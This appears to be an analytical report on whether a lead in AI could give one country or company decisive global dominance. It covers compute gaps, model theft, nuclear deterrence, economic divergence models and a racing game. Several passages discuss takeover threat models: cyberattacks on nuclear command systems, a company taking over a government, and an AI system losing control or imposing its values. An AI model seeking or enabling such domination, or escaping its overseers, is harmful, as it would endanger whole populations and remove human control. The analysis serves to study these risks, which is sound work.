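Public tests may also make followers look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks. Open models were about four to six months behind on tests with public questions, and eight to ten months behind on tests with private questions. One possible reason is that public questions, or close copies of them, end up in training data.

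The gap between companies' internal models may differ from the gap between their released ones. A company can use a new model for its own research long before releasing it, and Raschka notes that developers may have reached these scores earlier in private. If the leader holds each model back for four months and the follower for one, a three-month gap between releases means a six-month gap between internal models. Chinese companies may also have closed models better than their open ones, which would make the true gap smaller. The internal gap matters more for an intelligence explosion, because companies would use their internal models to do the research.

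Other estimates of the American lead are somewhat longer. Dan Wang puts it at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026). Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that China's lag could reach nine months because of export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one).

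All these figures measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, not how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. If the follower keeps improving at half the leader's pace, reaching that level will eventually take twice as long as the measured lag.

### A follower with fewer chips

China's AI may improve more slowly than America's once AI does the research, because China has far less computing power. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much, and considers this advantage more important than a few months' lead in research. Wang estimates about seven times as much. More computing power also lets a country run more AI workers in its economy and armed forces.

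Satellite images give some idea of the gap in computing power between the United States and China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China. It uses the size and number of the site's cooling units to estimate how much electricity the buildings could use, and combines this with chip sales to estimate the site's computing power. The estimate is equivalent to about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. The largest AI data centre in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power.

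One pair of data centres can't establish the ratio between two countries, but chip production also suggests that the US leads China. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce about 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia. Export controls limit how Huawei could expand, and Somala and Bye think it is unlikely to catch up by 2030. The gap between the two countries is smaller, probably because Nvidia sells to many countries and Chinese companies don't rely on Huawei alone.

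In the standard model with λ at 0.6, a ninefold compute advantage makes research about 3.7 times as fast. Suppose the leader in the earlier example again runs at ten times today's pace for six months, making 60 months' worth of progress. The follower starts three months later but runs at only 2.7 times today's pace. The gap then peaks at 52 months' progress instead of 30, and the follower catches up about 19 months after the leader stops, instead of three.

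This calculation probably overstates the follower's delay, because the follower knows which approaches worked and can copy them, skipping most of the failed experiments. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites an argument by Miles Brundage and Grace Werner that diminishing returns to data and computing power make it harder to advance the frontier than to catch up with it.

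The calculation also assumes that each country uses all its compute in one programme. One objection Parrack considers is that China might pool its compute while the United States can't. If the United States had nine times China's compute but split it equally among five companies, and China put all of its compute into one project, each American company would have less than twice as much as the Chinese project. An American company would also have to get far ahead of its American rivals before it could dominate anyone by itself.

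Even after the follower catches up in quality, the leader would still have more copies of its AI. The question of whether having more copies could be enough for dominance matters most if AI levels off near human level.

### What theft would change

A follower that steals the leader's model can close a gap of months in a day. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that AI companies can't currently prevent theft by a determined state. They report that people generally place the companies at level two or three on a security scale where level five means withstanding the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. They think companies are very unlikely to reach level four or five with a few months of quick fixes.

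A stolen model goes out of date faster when research is faster. Suppose a follower is 30 months behind, measured in progress at today's pace. It steals the leader's newest model and needs a month to get it working. If research is running at ten times today's pace, the leader will be ten months ahead by then. With equal compute and skill, the follower can keep the gap at ten months. With a ninth of the compute, the gap grows by more than seven months' progress every month and is back above 30 after three. A follower with few chips would therefore have to steal repeatedly, or steal near the end of the acceleration, to stay close.

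Distillation is easier than theft because the follower only needs access to the leader's product. But the leader can stop it by keeping its best models for internal use, which it might do anyway during an intelligence explosion. Rivals that rely on distillation would be hurt more than those that also have good researchers. Better security would also lengthen the lead, and AI could help provide it, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say it is unknown whether AI will help attackers or defenders more.

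### Whether a small gap could be decisive

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI capability as a series of numbered levels. People who favour racing often seem to assume that AI at some particular level would defeat anyone with weaker AI, even AI just one level below. Domination might instead depend on how many levels separate the two sides. AI at level 30 might then dominate a rival at level 15, while a rival at level 29 could still defend itself.

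This seems right about most military competition. A side with slightly worse AI can still use it to find flaws in its own computer systems, detect attacks and design countermeasures. Slightly worse AI can also do harm. Epoch AI found the open model GLM-5.3 to be six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, but reports that the model turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, for about $1,000 per browser version.

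A small difference in capability could still be decisive in some cases. For example, one actor's AI might find a flaw in a rival's command network that the rival's own AI can't find, even if the two are nearly equal on average. But the leader would need an advantage like this against every system the rival could use to retaliate, and would have to know that it had them all.

Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of months could be decisive because, in a rapid intelligence explosion, it could separate "roughly human-level AI systems" from substantially superhuman ones. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that a large enough gap could be decisive, but disagree with him about how likely such a gap is. If AI progress were twice as fast as today, a three-month lead would equal six months of progress at today's rate. If it were thirty times as fast, the same lead would equal seven and a half years.

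A lead measured in years of AI progress doesn't translate directly into years of progress in weapons. The Gulf War coalition's lead of 20 to 30 years was in weapons it had already built. For a three-month lead in AI to be worth 20 years of progress at today's rate, progress would have to speed up 80-fold. A smaller lead might be enough, because AI has been improving much faster than tanks or aircraft do. But a superior AI system can't defeat an army until someone turns its designs into equipment or uses it to attack through existing equipment.

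Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite an argument by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe that AI is unlikely to bring military dominance quickly. On this view, military strength depends mainly on large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones, and progress in robotics has been comparatively slow. Automated researchers might design a better drone quickly, but building a million of them requires materials, factories and time.

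Aschenbrenner allows for some of this delay. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he expects militaries without superintelligence to become hopelessly outclassed "within a matter of years". A follower three months behind with similar resources would have its own superintelligence long before then. His argument that a lead of months could be decisive is therefore strongest if the leader blocks the follower, has enough extra compute to stay ahead for years, or can win by means that don't require new factories.

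He also suggests that the leader might not need to fight. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in China's affairs, in return for limits on the spread of the technology. But China would have to believe that it couldn't catch up. If it expected to catch up in three months, it would have good reason to delay the negotiations.

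### Overcoming a nuclear deterrent

The hardest test of a decisive advantage is a rival with nuclear weapons. Even with weaker AI and no prospect of winning a war, such a rival can deter the leader by convincing the leader that some of the rival's weapons would survive an attack and reach their targets.

To disarm a nuclear-armed rival, the leader would have to succeed almost perfectly. Suppose the rival has 600 warheads and the leader destroys 95% of them before launch, leaving 30. If missile defences have a 99% chance of stopping each of those, independently of the others, there is still a 26% chance that at least one gets through. A single problem affecting all the defences, such as a decoy they weren't designed to recognise, could let through many more. The leader couldn't rehearse the whole attack against the real arsenal, so it would have to rely on its own estimates of whether the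 attack would work.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes fears that AI could locate and destroy submarines and mobile missile launchers, or create an impenetrable missile defence. It also discusses new threats to the command systems leaders use to order a launch. Some of these possibilities would require more new equipment than others, and so would be harder to achieve during a short lead.

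Submarines and mobile launchers survive mainly because the attacker doesn't know where they are. AI could combine faint signals from many sensors better than human analysts can, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think AI might make preventive strikes much less risky for the attacker. But software can't recover information that no sensor collects, so the leader might have to build and position many more sensors. It would then need weapons close enough to destroy every target before the target moved or fired.

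Missile defence needs even more production. Aschenbrenner suggests that robot factories could make thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile, but only if there is an "industrial explosion", meaning very rapid growth in manufacturing. That would probably take years and be visible from space. The rival could respond by building more missiles and decoys, or by delivering weapons in ways that avoid the defences.

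A cyberattack on command systems suits a short lead best, because it needs little new hardware. Amadori and colleagues write that supporters of the dominance doctrine expect, among other capabilities, cyberwarfare that could disable an enemy's ability to retaliate. Rendall and colleagues add that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that an attacker had already compromised its systems. But disrupting communications leaves the weapons intact. A state that feared such an attack could keep some systems off any network and give commanders authority to launch if they lost contact. The Soviet Union partly automated retaliation with its "dead hand" system.

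In a 2025 RAND essay, the political scientist James Fearon is more confident in deterrence. According to Rendall and colleagues, he argues that countermeasures could defeat attempts to neutralise nuclear weapons, and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. They also cite him among the sceptics who stress that brilliant ideas must still go through procurement and production before anyone can use them.

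The main doubt about this argument is that nobody knows what a system far beyond human ability would discover, so countermeasures that work against the attacks people can think of might fail against others. But the follower's AI would also look for countermeasures, and its task would be easier because it would need to save only a few weapons, while the attacker would have to stop nearly all of them. Deterrence therefore looks likely to survive a gap of two or three years' progress if the gap lasts for only a few months. It looks much less secure against a leader that keeps a large lead in superintelligence for several years and builds whatever it designs.

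A leader might also weaken a nuclear power without giving it a clear reason to retaliate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that autonomous weapons could cause havoc without obviously crossing a nuclear red line. A government facing small drone attacks or repeated failures of its electrical grid might hesitate to start a nuclear war over any one of them, and so gradually lose much of its power. The leader would still risk nuclear retaliation, because it can't be sure where the red line is.

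It is also hard for a leader to know whether its advantage is decisive. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so each side may reach a different conclusion about who would win. A leader might hold back when it has enough power to dominate, or attack when it doesn't. A rival that believes, even wrongly, that it is about to lose its deterrent may be quicker to use its weapons in a crisis, so an advantage too small for domination could still cause a nuclear war.

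A leader seeking world domination would have to solve these problems for every other nuclear power, including any that allied against it. It would also have to keep control of the AI that made the attack possible. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the rapid acceleration needed to open a large gap makes losing control more likely.

### Defeating a country and imposing one's will on it

In Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, the wars that Mateusz cites as failures, the United States could destroy almost any target it found. It had much more trouble creating a government that would survive without it, because that depended on millions of people cooperating or at least giving up resistance. China is far stronger than any of these opponents were, so this would presumably be even harder there.

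The most extreme comparison is North Sentinel Island in the Bay of Bengal, where tens or hundreds of people live with Stone Age technology. They have violently resisted outsiders' attempts at contact. Mateusz suggests that if such a large technological gap doesn't let industrial countries impose their will on them, an AI system might have to provide an even larger one.

The island is weak evidence for this because hardly anyone has a strong reason to control it. India forbids people to approach, partly to protect the islanders from disease, and could occupy the island quickly if it were willing to harm them. Mateusz acknowledges that outsiders have little to gain there, that the cultural gap is unusually large, and that technology probably doesn't translate simply into the ability to impose one's will. The example shows that a stronger party may leave a weaker one alone, but not that the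 stronger party would be unable to take control.

The wars are better evidence, though they differ from an AI conflict in several ways. The United States was fighting far from home for limited aims, and it could leave without endangering its survival. The Soviet Union and China supported its opponents in Vietnam, but if one actor had a decisive advantage, no rival of equal strength would be left to support the resistance. The United States was also short of soldiers, people who spoke the language, and reliable information about who was fighting it, among other things that advanced AI might supply. Amadori and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks and co-authors that AI surveillance could make a totalitarian regime unshakeable.

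The comparison also depends on what domination means. Bostrom uses "singleton" for a world order in which one decision-making body can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain. Such a body could leave most countries' laws and customs alone, as long as it stopped them from building competing AI or weapons. The failure to install a friendly government in Kabul is less relevant to a plan for destroying every rival data centre and preventing anyone from rebuilding than to a plan for spreading democracy.

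Mateusz's standard is whether the United States could impose its values without causing morally unacceptable harm. The historical cases give good reason to doubt that it could, even with much better technology. They give less reason to doubt that a government, or an AI system acting for itself, could impose its values if it didn't mind how many people it killed.

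## Whether one side could still dominate if progress stopped at human level

If AI levelled off at human-level knowledge work, followers would soon match the leader in the quality of their AI, but the leader could still have many more AI workers. Whether that would let it dominate depends on which other resources stay scarce once skilled thinking is abundant.

### Cheap cognitive labour

Genewein and colleagues argue that a plateau would still bring "cognitive industrialization", in which the mental work AI can already do becomes a cheap, standard product sold by many suppliers. The cost of a fixed AI task falls fourfold each year, a rate that would reduce a $1 billion workload to about $250,000 in six years. This decline requires only better chips and more efficient software, not smarter AI.

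One of their examples is an AI project that translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. If costs keep falling, almost anyone could eventually afford a project like that. The prices customers pay for a fixed level of AI performance have fallen even faster since 2023, by a factor of five to thirteen a year, though competition between sellers explains some of the drop.

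Costs could fall more slowly if most useful work needs larger models, or if companies use much of their new computing power for research. Genewein and colleagues also make an exception for contests such as cyber-defence, where cheaper AI leads both attackers and defenders to use far more of it. This exception matters most to whether one side could dominate. A company needs a limited amount of bookkeeping, so a rival with nine times as many chips gains little once both can afford all they need. But an army that can search its enemy's software for flaws nine times as thoroughly as the enemy can may gain a great deal, even if each search costs little.

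### Who gains when capability is common

A country could have the same AI models as its rivals and still be unable to run many copies. Anyone who has a model can duplicate it, but running the copies requires chips, which are hard to make and easy to withhold. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that a handful of firms control chip design, chip manufacture and the most important chipmaking equipment.

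Ownership of computing power is also becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Huawei's already small output of AI computing power could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips.

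Money can widen the gap in chips. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes a cycle in which computing power leads to better models, better models attract customers, and the revenue pays for more computing power. By Epoch AI's count, China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, so they have much less to reinvest. A plateau would weaken this cycle because more computing power would no longer produce better models, though firms could still use it to run more copies of a model, either to sell or to use themselves.

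Electricity could matter more than chips. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) points out that if chips stopped becoming more energy-efficient, doubling the amount of machine thinking would take twice as much energy. The country that built power stations fastest would then have an advantage that its rivals couldn't copy.

Knowledge work also needs factories, raw materials and manual workers, and most of these are outside the United States. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) describes a scenario in which American AI tells German workers how to build robots in German factories. A single American AI company could charge a monopoly price and keep most of the profit. If several AI companies competed, the German firms might keep most of it. The robots would be in Germany either way. Competition would probably be fiercest after a plateau, when many suppliers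 would sell nearly the same product. Much of the gain would then go to whoever owned the factories, minerals and power stations.

*Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) simulates the American and Chinese economies and finds that America keeps a stable lead while AI assists people. Once AI works independently, the number of AI workers and their ability determine growth, and China has great potential to catch up because both are rising quickly there. This result depends on China continuing to add AI workers, which its chip shortage makes doubtful.

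### When an economic lead feeds itself

Technological leads have usually eroded. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a post about a report of the same name from the research organisation RAND, gives Britain's lead in machinery and America's in semiconductors as examples. The post adds that countries with equally good AI can still have very unequal economies. The report (Sytsma, 2026) models when that would happen. Its title refers to a regime in which economic feedback keeps widening the leader's advantage until the follower can't catch up.

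The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks four gaps between them:

- **Technology (T):** how much more the leader gets from each unit of labour because its methods are better.
- **Deployment (D):** how much more labour the leader has because it puts more AI to work.
- **Hardware (H):** how much more capacity the leader has for running AI.
- **Capital:** how much more the leader has of other productive assets, such as factories and buildings.

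Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio. A gap of 0 means the blocs are equal, 0.7 means the leader has about twice as much, and 4.6 means it has 100 times as much.

The first feedback loop runs between technology and deployment. Let u be the strength with which using AI improves technology, and v the strength with which better technology leads to more use. (Sytsma calls these β and ρ, but β already has another meaning in the growth model.) Let q and s be the rates at which the technology and deployment gaps would close by themselves, for instance because the follower imitates the leader. If hardware is plentiful, the gaps change at the rates

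dT/dt = uD − qT

dD/dt = vT − sD

and they keep widening if

u × v > q × s

To see why, suppose the deployment gap stays fixed for a while. The technology gap then settles at u/q times the deployment gap. A technology gap of that size supports a deployment gap v/s times as large. Together, these two steps multiply the original deployment gap by uv/(qs), so it grows if uv/(qs) is greater than 1.

Two of Sytsma's illustrative cases show the difference. Suppose the technology gap (T) and the deployment gap (D) both start at 0.1 and capital adjusts quickly. The income gap is then T + D, or 0.2, which means the leader's income is 22% higher than the follower's.

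In the converging case, u is 0.05, v is 0.1, and both closing rates are 0.25. The loop's strength is 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, well below the product of the closing rates, 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. The leader's income advantage falls to about 10% after four years and less than 4% after ten.

In the diverging case, u and v are both 0.9, and both closing rates are 0.2. The loop's strength, u times v, is 0.81, far above the product of the closing rates, 0.04, and the gaps double every year. The gaps are logarithms, so each doubling squares the ratio of the two incomes. The leader is 50% richer after one year, five times as rich after three years, and 100 times as rich after about four and a half years.

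No economy could grow like that for long, because the leader would run out of chips and power. When hardware is scarce, the leader can use only as much AI as it can run, so H takes the place of D in both learning and income. Let m be the strength with which higher income leads to more hardware, and w the rate at which the hardware gap would close by itself. With fast capital adjustment,

dH/dt = m(T + H) − wH

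and the gaps widen if

u × m > q × (w − m)

In the reinvestment loop, higher income pays for hardware, more hardware lets the leader use more AI, using AI improves technology, and better technology raises income again. The closing rate for hardware falls from w to w − m because having more hardware helps the leader buy still more.

The diverging case still diverges under this condition. With m at 0.1 and w at 0.2, the left side is 0.09 and the right side is 0.02. But the gaps now take four and a half years to double, and a leader that starts 22% richer than its rival needs about 20 years to become 100 times as rich as its rival.

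A lead can also widen so slowly that it hardly matters. If u is 0.4, m is 0.05, and q and w are both 0.15, the left side is 0.02 and the right side is 0.015, so the lead grows. But an income advantage of 22% takes about 37 years to reach 50%.

Capital mostly affects when incomes diverge. When hardware is plentiful, slow investment delays the divergence but can't prevent it. If investors respond slowly, the technology and deployment gaps raise the leader's income by less at first, because it doesn't yet have the factories to match its productivity.

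### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each. The leader began with a temporary advantage lasting 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and capital adjusted either quickly or slowly, which gave eight combinations with 500 runs each. For each run, Sytsma drew the strengths of the feedbacks and most other values at random from wide ranges, with every value in a range equally likely.

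The gaps closed in about 21% of runs. In 51%, the leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower. In the remaining 28%, the two diverged more slowly, and the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years.

The share of runs that reached a 100-fold gap rose from 39% with a three-month advantage and slow capital to 62% with a two-year advantage and fast capital. The length of the advantage mainly affected how far the gaps widened within 20 years and had almost no effect on whether they widened or closed.

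A 100-fold gap would be extreme. If the leader spent 10% of its income on hardware, its annual hardware spending would be ten times the follower's entire annual economic output.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 depended on an intelligence explosion, which the model represents as a technology gap that widens by itself (negative q). The reinvestment loop accounted for another 80, and the deployment loop alone for the remaining 2. Runs that began with a strong deployment loop usually ran short of hardware, after which reinvestment drove the divergence.

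Only the runs without an explosion resemble a plateau. Sytsma drew q evenly from −0.50 to 0.30, so about five eighths of the runs had a negative q and therefore an explosion. Of the roughly 1,500 runs without one, about 44% diverged, but only about 5% reached a 100-fold gap, compared with about 78% of the runs with an explosion. The runs with an explosion took about ten years on average to reach that gap, and the few that reached it without one took longer.

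Sytsma then tested whether the follower could still prevent a 100-fold gap by acting once the leader was five times as rich. A denial policy restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and makes it harder for it to turn income into more hardware. A containment policy uses technical standards, purchasing rules and similar measures to limit how widely other countries adopt the leader's AI.

| | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
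|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached a 100-fold gap | 1,942 of about 2,500 | 82 of about 1,500 |
| Share of these that weak denial prevented | 3% | 30% |
| Share that medium denial prevented | 6% | 68% |
| Share that strong denial prevented | 12% | 93% |
| Share that strong containment prevented | 1% | 19% |

Acting earlier helped most when there was an explosion. In those cases, strong denial prevented about a quarter of the 100-fold gaps if it began soon enough.

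The interventions were easier than real policies would be, because they cost the follower nothing and the leader didn't retaliate. A country with a fifth of its rival's income could restrict the rival's chips only if it or its allies controlled something the rival couldn't replace. The interventions also had a weak effect on explosions partly because Sytsma chose small ones. Medium denial changed the technology gap's growth rate by 0.04 a year, whereas an explosion could set that rate as high as 0.50.

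### How well the model fits a plateau

The simulations show how a lead could become self-sustaining, but not how likely that is, because the shares of runs depend on the ranges Sytsma chose for the parameters. If Sytsma had drawn q from −0.10 to 0.30, a quarter of the runs would have had an explosion instead of five eighths, and far fewer would have reached a 100-fold gap. Sytsma also drew u and v from 0 to 1 because there is no historical evidence about them. In runs without an explosion, the average of u × v is therefore about seven times the average of q × s, so the deployment loop usually starts out strong enough to diverge.

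The model also assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly, including manual labour. If AI plateaued at human-level knowledge work, people would still do most of the building, repairing and nursing. Sytsma finds that if AI is a weaker substitute, a lead in deployment matters only in proportion to AI's share of all effective labour. If AI supplies a fifth of that labour, using 10% more AI raises the total by about 2%.

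Sytsma concludes that this would change the timing of dominance but wouldn't rule it out, because AI's share could keep growing. That conclusion still assumes that AI and people are fairly good substitutes. If thinking and manual work are complements, the supply of manual workers would limit the economy no matter how many AI workers it had.

Both loops also depend on u, the improvement in technology that comes from using AI. If a plateau stopped that improvement, u would be zero and neither condition for divergence could hold anywhere in Sytsma's ranges, so the leader's advantage would fade. But the technology gap covers production methods in general, so u could stay above zero after AI stopped improving. AI workers that got no smarter could still learn to design better robots, factories and power stations. A plateau therefore blocks this route only if other technology also stops improving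 or spreads quickly to the follower.

Sytsma leaves open whether an economically dominant country could force others to obey. Even a much poorer country could keep a nuclear deterrent. But unlike a leader with only a brief advantage in AI, a leader with a lasting economic advantage would have the time and factories to build sensors, interceptors and drones for decades.

### Outgrowing everyone else

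World domination would require an advantage over all rivals, not just one. Forethought's essay considers whether a country could achieve this peacefully by outgrowing the rest of the world. If AI and robots could do all work, an economy could use its output to build more of them, which would produce more output. Growth would then speed up as the economy got larger, and the largest economy would pull away from the others.

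The other countries could trade with one another and grow as a single bloc, so the leader would need more than half of world output at the start. The United States has about a quarter. Forethought notes that Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and suggests that a similar rise could take the American share to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half. Forethought thinks the most likely route to dominance is an alliance that extends today's export controls on chips to outgrow authoritarian countries.

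Forethought's main doubt is whether the leader could stop its technology from spreading. American companies would want to sell AI services and robots abroad, and foreign buyers could take the robots apart to learn how they worked. To prevent this, the government would have to block sales that made the country richer. A small group that had seized power might do that, but a democracy with competing companies would find it much harder.

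A plateau at human-level knowledge work would delay this route because robots would still need to improve, but a broader plateau would end it. The leader would stop growing at the limits of technology, and the others would catch up. It could make its advantage permanent only by taking unclaimed resources. Forethought's main example is solar energy in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's output reaches the Earth.

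A single company would find it even harder to dominate. In Forethought's scenario, a company first gains a monopoly on the best AI and then builds up more physical capital than the roughly $400 trillion held by the rest of the world. If it started with $1 trillion, it would have to double its capital nine times before it lost the monopoly. It could not gain that monopoly at all if many companies had equally good AI.

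### Slow progress and secret discoveries

A leader might also dominate by keeping its discoveries secret. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, assumed that AI would cause something like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times as fast, with many competitors and no sudden jump. Kokotajlo estimated at least a 30% chance that one AI project could still gain a decisive strategic advantage.

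Kokotajlo claims that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have defeated the whole world of 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for instance, had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If progress were 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of four months to three years would be worth as much as a 30-year lead was then, and technology companies often have leads of that length.

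Companies can also keep secrets better than whole economies can. Britain tried and failed to stop its early industrial technology from spreading. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American atomic bomb project, but still built its own bomb four years after the United States did.

Kokotajlo expected the leader's advantage to grow. In a simple model, every project can use all published ideas plus its own secret ones, and projects with more ideas discover new ones faster. The project with the most secrets therefore gains new secrets fastest, even if the rest of the world combined discovers more.

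A few months later, in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo explained a serious flaw in the argument, which was that it treated a lead in ideas as a lead in time. Suppose a project has 90 secret ideas and its closest rival discovers 30 a year, so the project is three years ahead. If both become ten times as fast, the rival discovers 300 a year, and the project's 90 ideas give it a lead of less than four months. To stay three years ahead, it would need 900.

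Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the time gap stays at three seconds. If most of the acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars, just as published ideas help both projects, the time gap shrinks. Keeping a three-year lead throughout the acceleration would then be almost as hard as it was in the twentieth century to turn a three-year lead into a 30-year one.

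Despite the correction, Kokotajlo still believes that faster progress shortens the lead in time an actor needs to dominate. When a reader suggested that dominance might depend on the lead in ideas, he agreed that this could be a better model. If it is, a lead of a few months could still be decisive, provided the leader had enough secret ideas.

Kokotajlo also thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically important research when the acceleration began could probably gain a decisive advantage. The original argument was partly a reply to Paul Christiano, who doubted that a company could do this but agreed that a major power might pull ahead and win a war easily. Kokotajlo answered that a company could take over a government instead of fighting it.

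After a plateau, every country would have access to AI researchers of equal ability, so the leader's advantage would depend mainly on how many it could run. In the earlier example, nine times as much computing power made research about 3.7 times as fast. If the same were true of weapons research and neither side copied the other, the follower would be more than seven years behind after ten years. If each side copied half of what the other found, and their discoveries didn't overlap, the follower would be only about three years behind.

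Secrecy could therefore matter as much as computing power. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* predicts that leaks will fall sharply once AI systems rather than people hold the important secrets. That would help a leader whose AI was also better at stopping cyberattacks. But after a plateau, the attackers would have equally good AI, and the leader would still have to hide any weapon it built or tested in the open.

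### How far a plateau would lower the risk

A plateau would greatly reduce the risk of a quick takeover. The leader would have better AI for at most a few months, and would then have to win by building more chips, power stations and weapons than its rivals. Rivals could see this buildup and would have years to copy the leader's methods, form alliances or threaten retaliation. In Sytsma's simulations, extreme gaps were far rarer without an explosion, and the follower could usually prevent them by acting in time. The exact figures depend on arbitrary ranges, but the difference makes sense because building hardware takes longer than improving software.

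The risk of a slow takeover would remain. It would be highest if a country or alliance controlled most of the world's chips, kept its discoveries secret and automated physical work before others could. Export controls are already a step toward the first of these conditions. To take over, the leader would have to keep these advantages for a decade or more without its rivals stopping it.

A plateau at human level gives the least protection against domination in tasks where large numbers of human-level AIs are enough, such as searching for software flaws. A country with far more chips could run more of these AIs, and so could find and exploit flaws faster than its rivals could repair them, although this alone would not destroy a nuclear arsenal.

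Progress could also restart. Every major developer would keep looking for a way past the plateau, and the one with the most computing power could test the most ideas. If it succeeded, it would also have the most chips to run the new system on. A later breakthrough could therefore be more dangerous if one side had kept adding chips during a long plateau.

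## How the prospect of dominance drives a race, and whether a halt can be chosen

Governments and companies have to choose how fast to develop AI before anyone knows where progress will stop. Their choices depend on what they believe about a decisive strategic advantage, and those beliefs may be wrong. Two states that both think superintelligence would let its owner dominate the world have a reason to race, even if progress would stall next year anyway. They may never race if neither thinks so, even if such an advantage is within reach.

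Mistaken beliefs have driven arms races before. In the late 1950s, many American politicians thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. The United States was actually ahead, but fear of a "missile gap" helped produce a large American build-up.

### A game of racing and pausing

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use game theory to work out when two states would race to superintelligence and when they would pause. Each state makes one choice, to race or to pause, and wants the best result for itself. It can end up with one of three outcomes:

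- **A safe win** is worth 1.
- **A safe loss** is worth 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. If W is 1, the loser gets nothing. If W is 0, the loser does as well as the winner.
- **A catastrophe**, in which the winner loses control of its superintelligence, costs both states C. This cost can be greater than 1, because human extinction could be much worse than winning is good.

A state that pauses takes every precaution, so if it wins, it wins safely. A state that races has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. In return, racing makes it more likely to win. If the two states are equally capable, one that races while the other pauses wins with probability

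1 / (1 + e^(−0.15/σ))

where σ (sigma) stands for uncertainty about the technology. When σ is small, speed almost settles who wins. When it is large, luck matters more. A state's expected payoff is

P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [t(1 − W) − (1 − t)C]

where s is the chance that its own victory would be safe and t is the chance that its rival's would be. Each is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races.

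Suppose the winner takes everything (W = 1) and a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good (C = 1). For two equal rivals, the formula gives these payoffs:

| What the state and its rival do | Payoff if σ = 0.1 | Payoff if σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The state races, its rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| The state pauses, its rival races | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Both race | 0.28 | 0.28 |

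With σ at 0.1, a mutual pause isn't stable. Each state gets 0.57 instead of 0.50 by racing against a rival that pauses, and 0.28 instead of 0.06 by racing against a rival that races. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, yet both end up with 0.28 instead of the 0.50 they would get if both paused.

With σ at 0.2, a mutual pause is stable, because a state that broke it would get a payoff of 0.48 instead of 0.50. A mutual race is also stable, since pausing alone would reduce a state's payoff from 0.28 to 0.22. Which one happens depends on what each state expects the other to do.

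Greater uncertainty makes a mutual pause easier to sustain because it makes cutting corners less useful. At σ = 0.1, a state that races alone wins 82% of the time, with a 69% chance of a safe win and a 12% chance of catastrophe. At σ = 0.2, it wins 68% of the time, and its chance of a safe win falls to 58%, while the chance of catastrophe falls only to 10%. Raising σ from 0.1 to 0.2 also lowers the minimum C at which a mutual pause is stable from 1.59 to 0.76.

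In Roussel and colleagues' formulas, someone always builds superintelligence, so σ affects only who does, although they describe it as uncertainty about whether anyone can. Suppose we add to the game a 50% chance that progress stalls, and a stall leaves both states equally well off whatever they chose. In the first case, this halves the gain from breaking a pause, from about 0.07 to 0.04, but the state still gains by racing.

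The chance of a stall changes the decision only if racing has drawbacks of its own, such as expense and hostility. If those drawbacks came to 0.05, a state that was sure someone would succeed would break the pause, while a state that thought a stall was 50% likely would keep it. But even the second state would race if it expected its rival to, because the gain from racing would then be about 0.11. Doubts about the technology can therefore keep a pause going but may not be enough to end a race.

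Beliefs about how decisive a lead would be matter more directly. In the first case, a mutual pause becomes stable once the loser can expect to get about 23% as much as the winner. A government that thinks its nuclear deterrent would survive, or that it could copy the leader's AI within months, has less reason to race.

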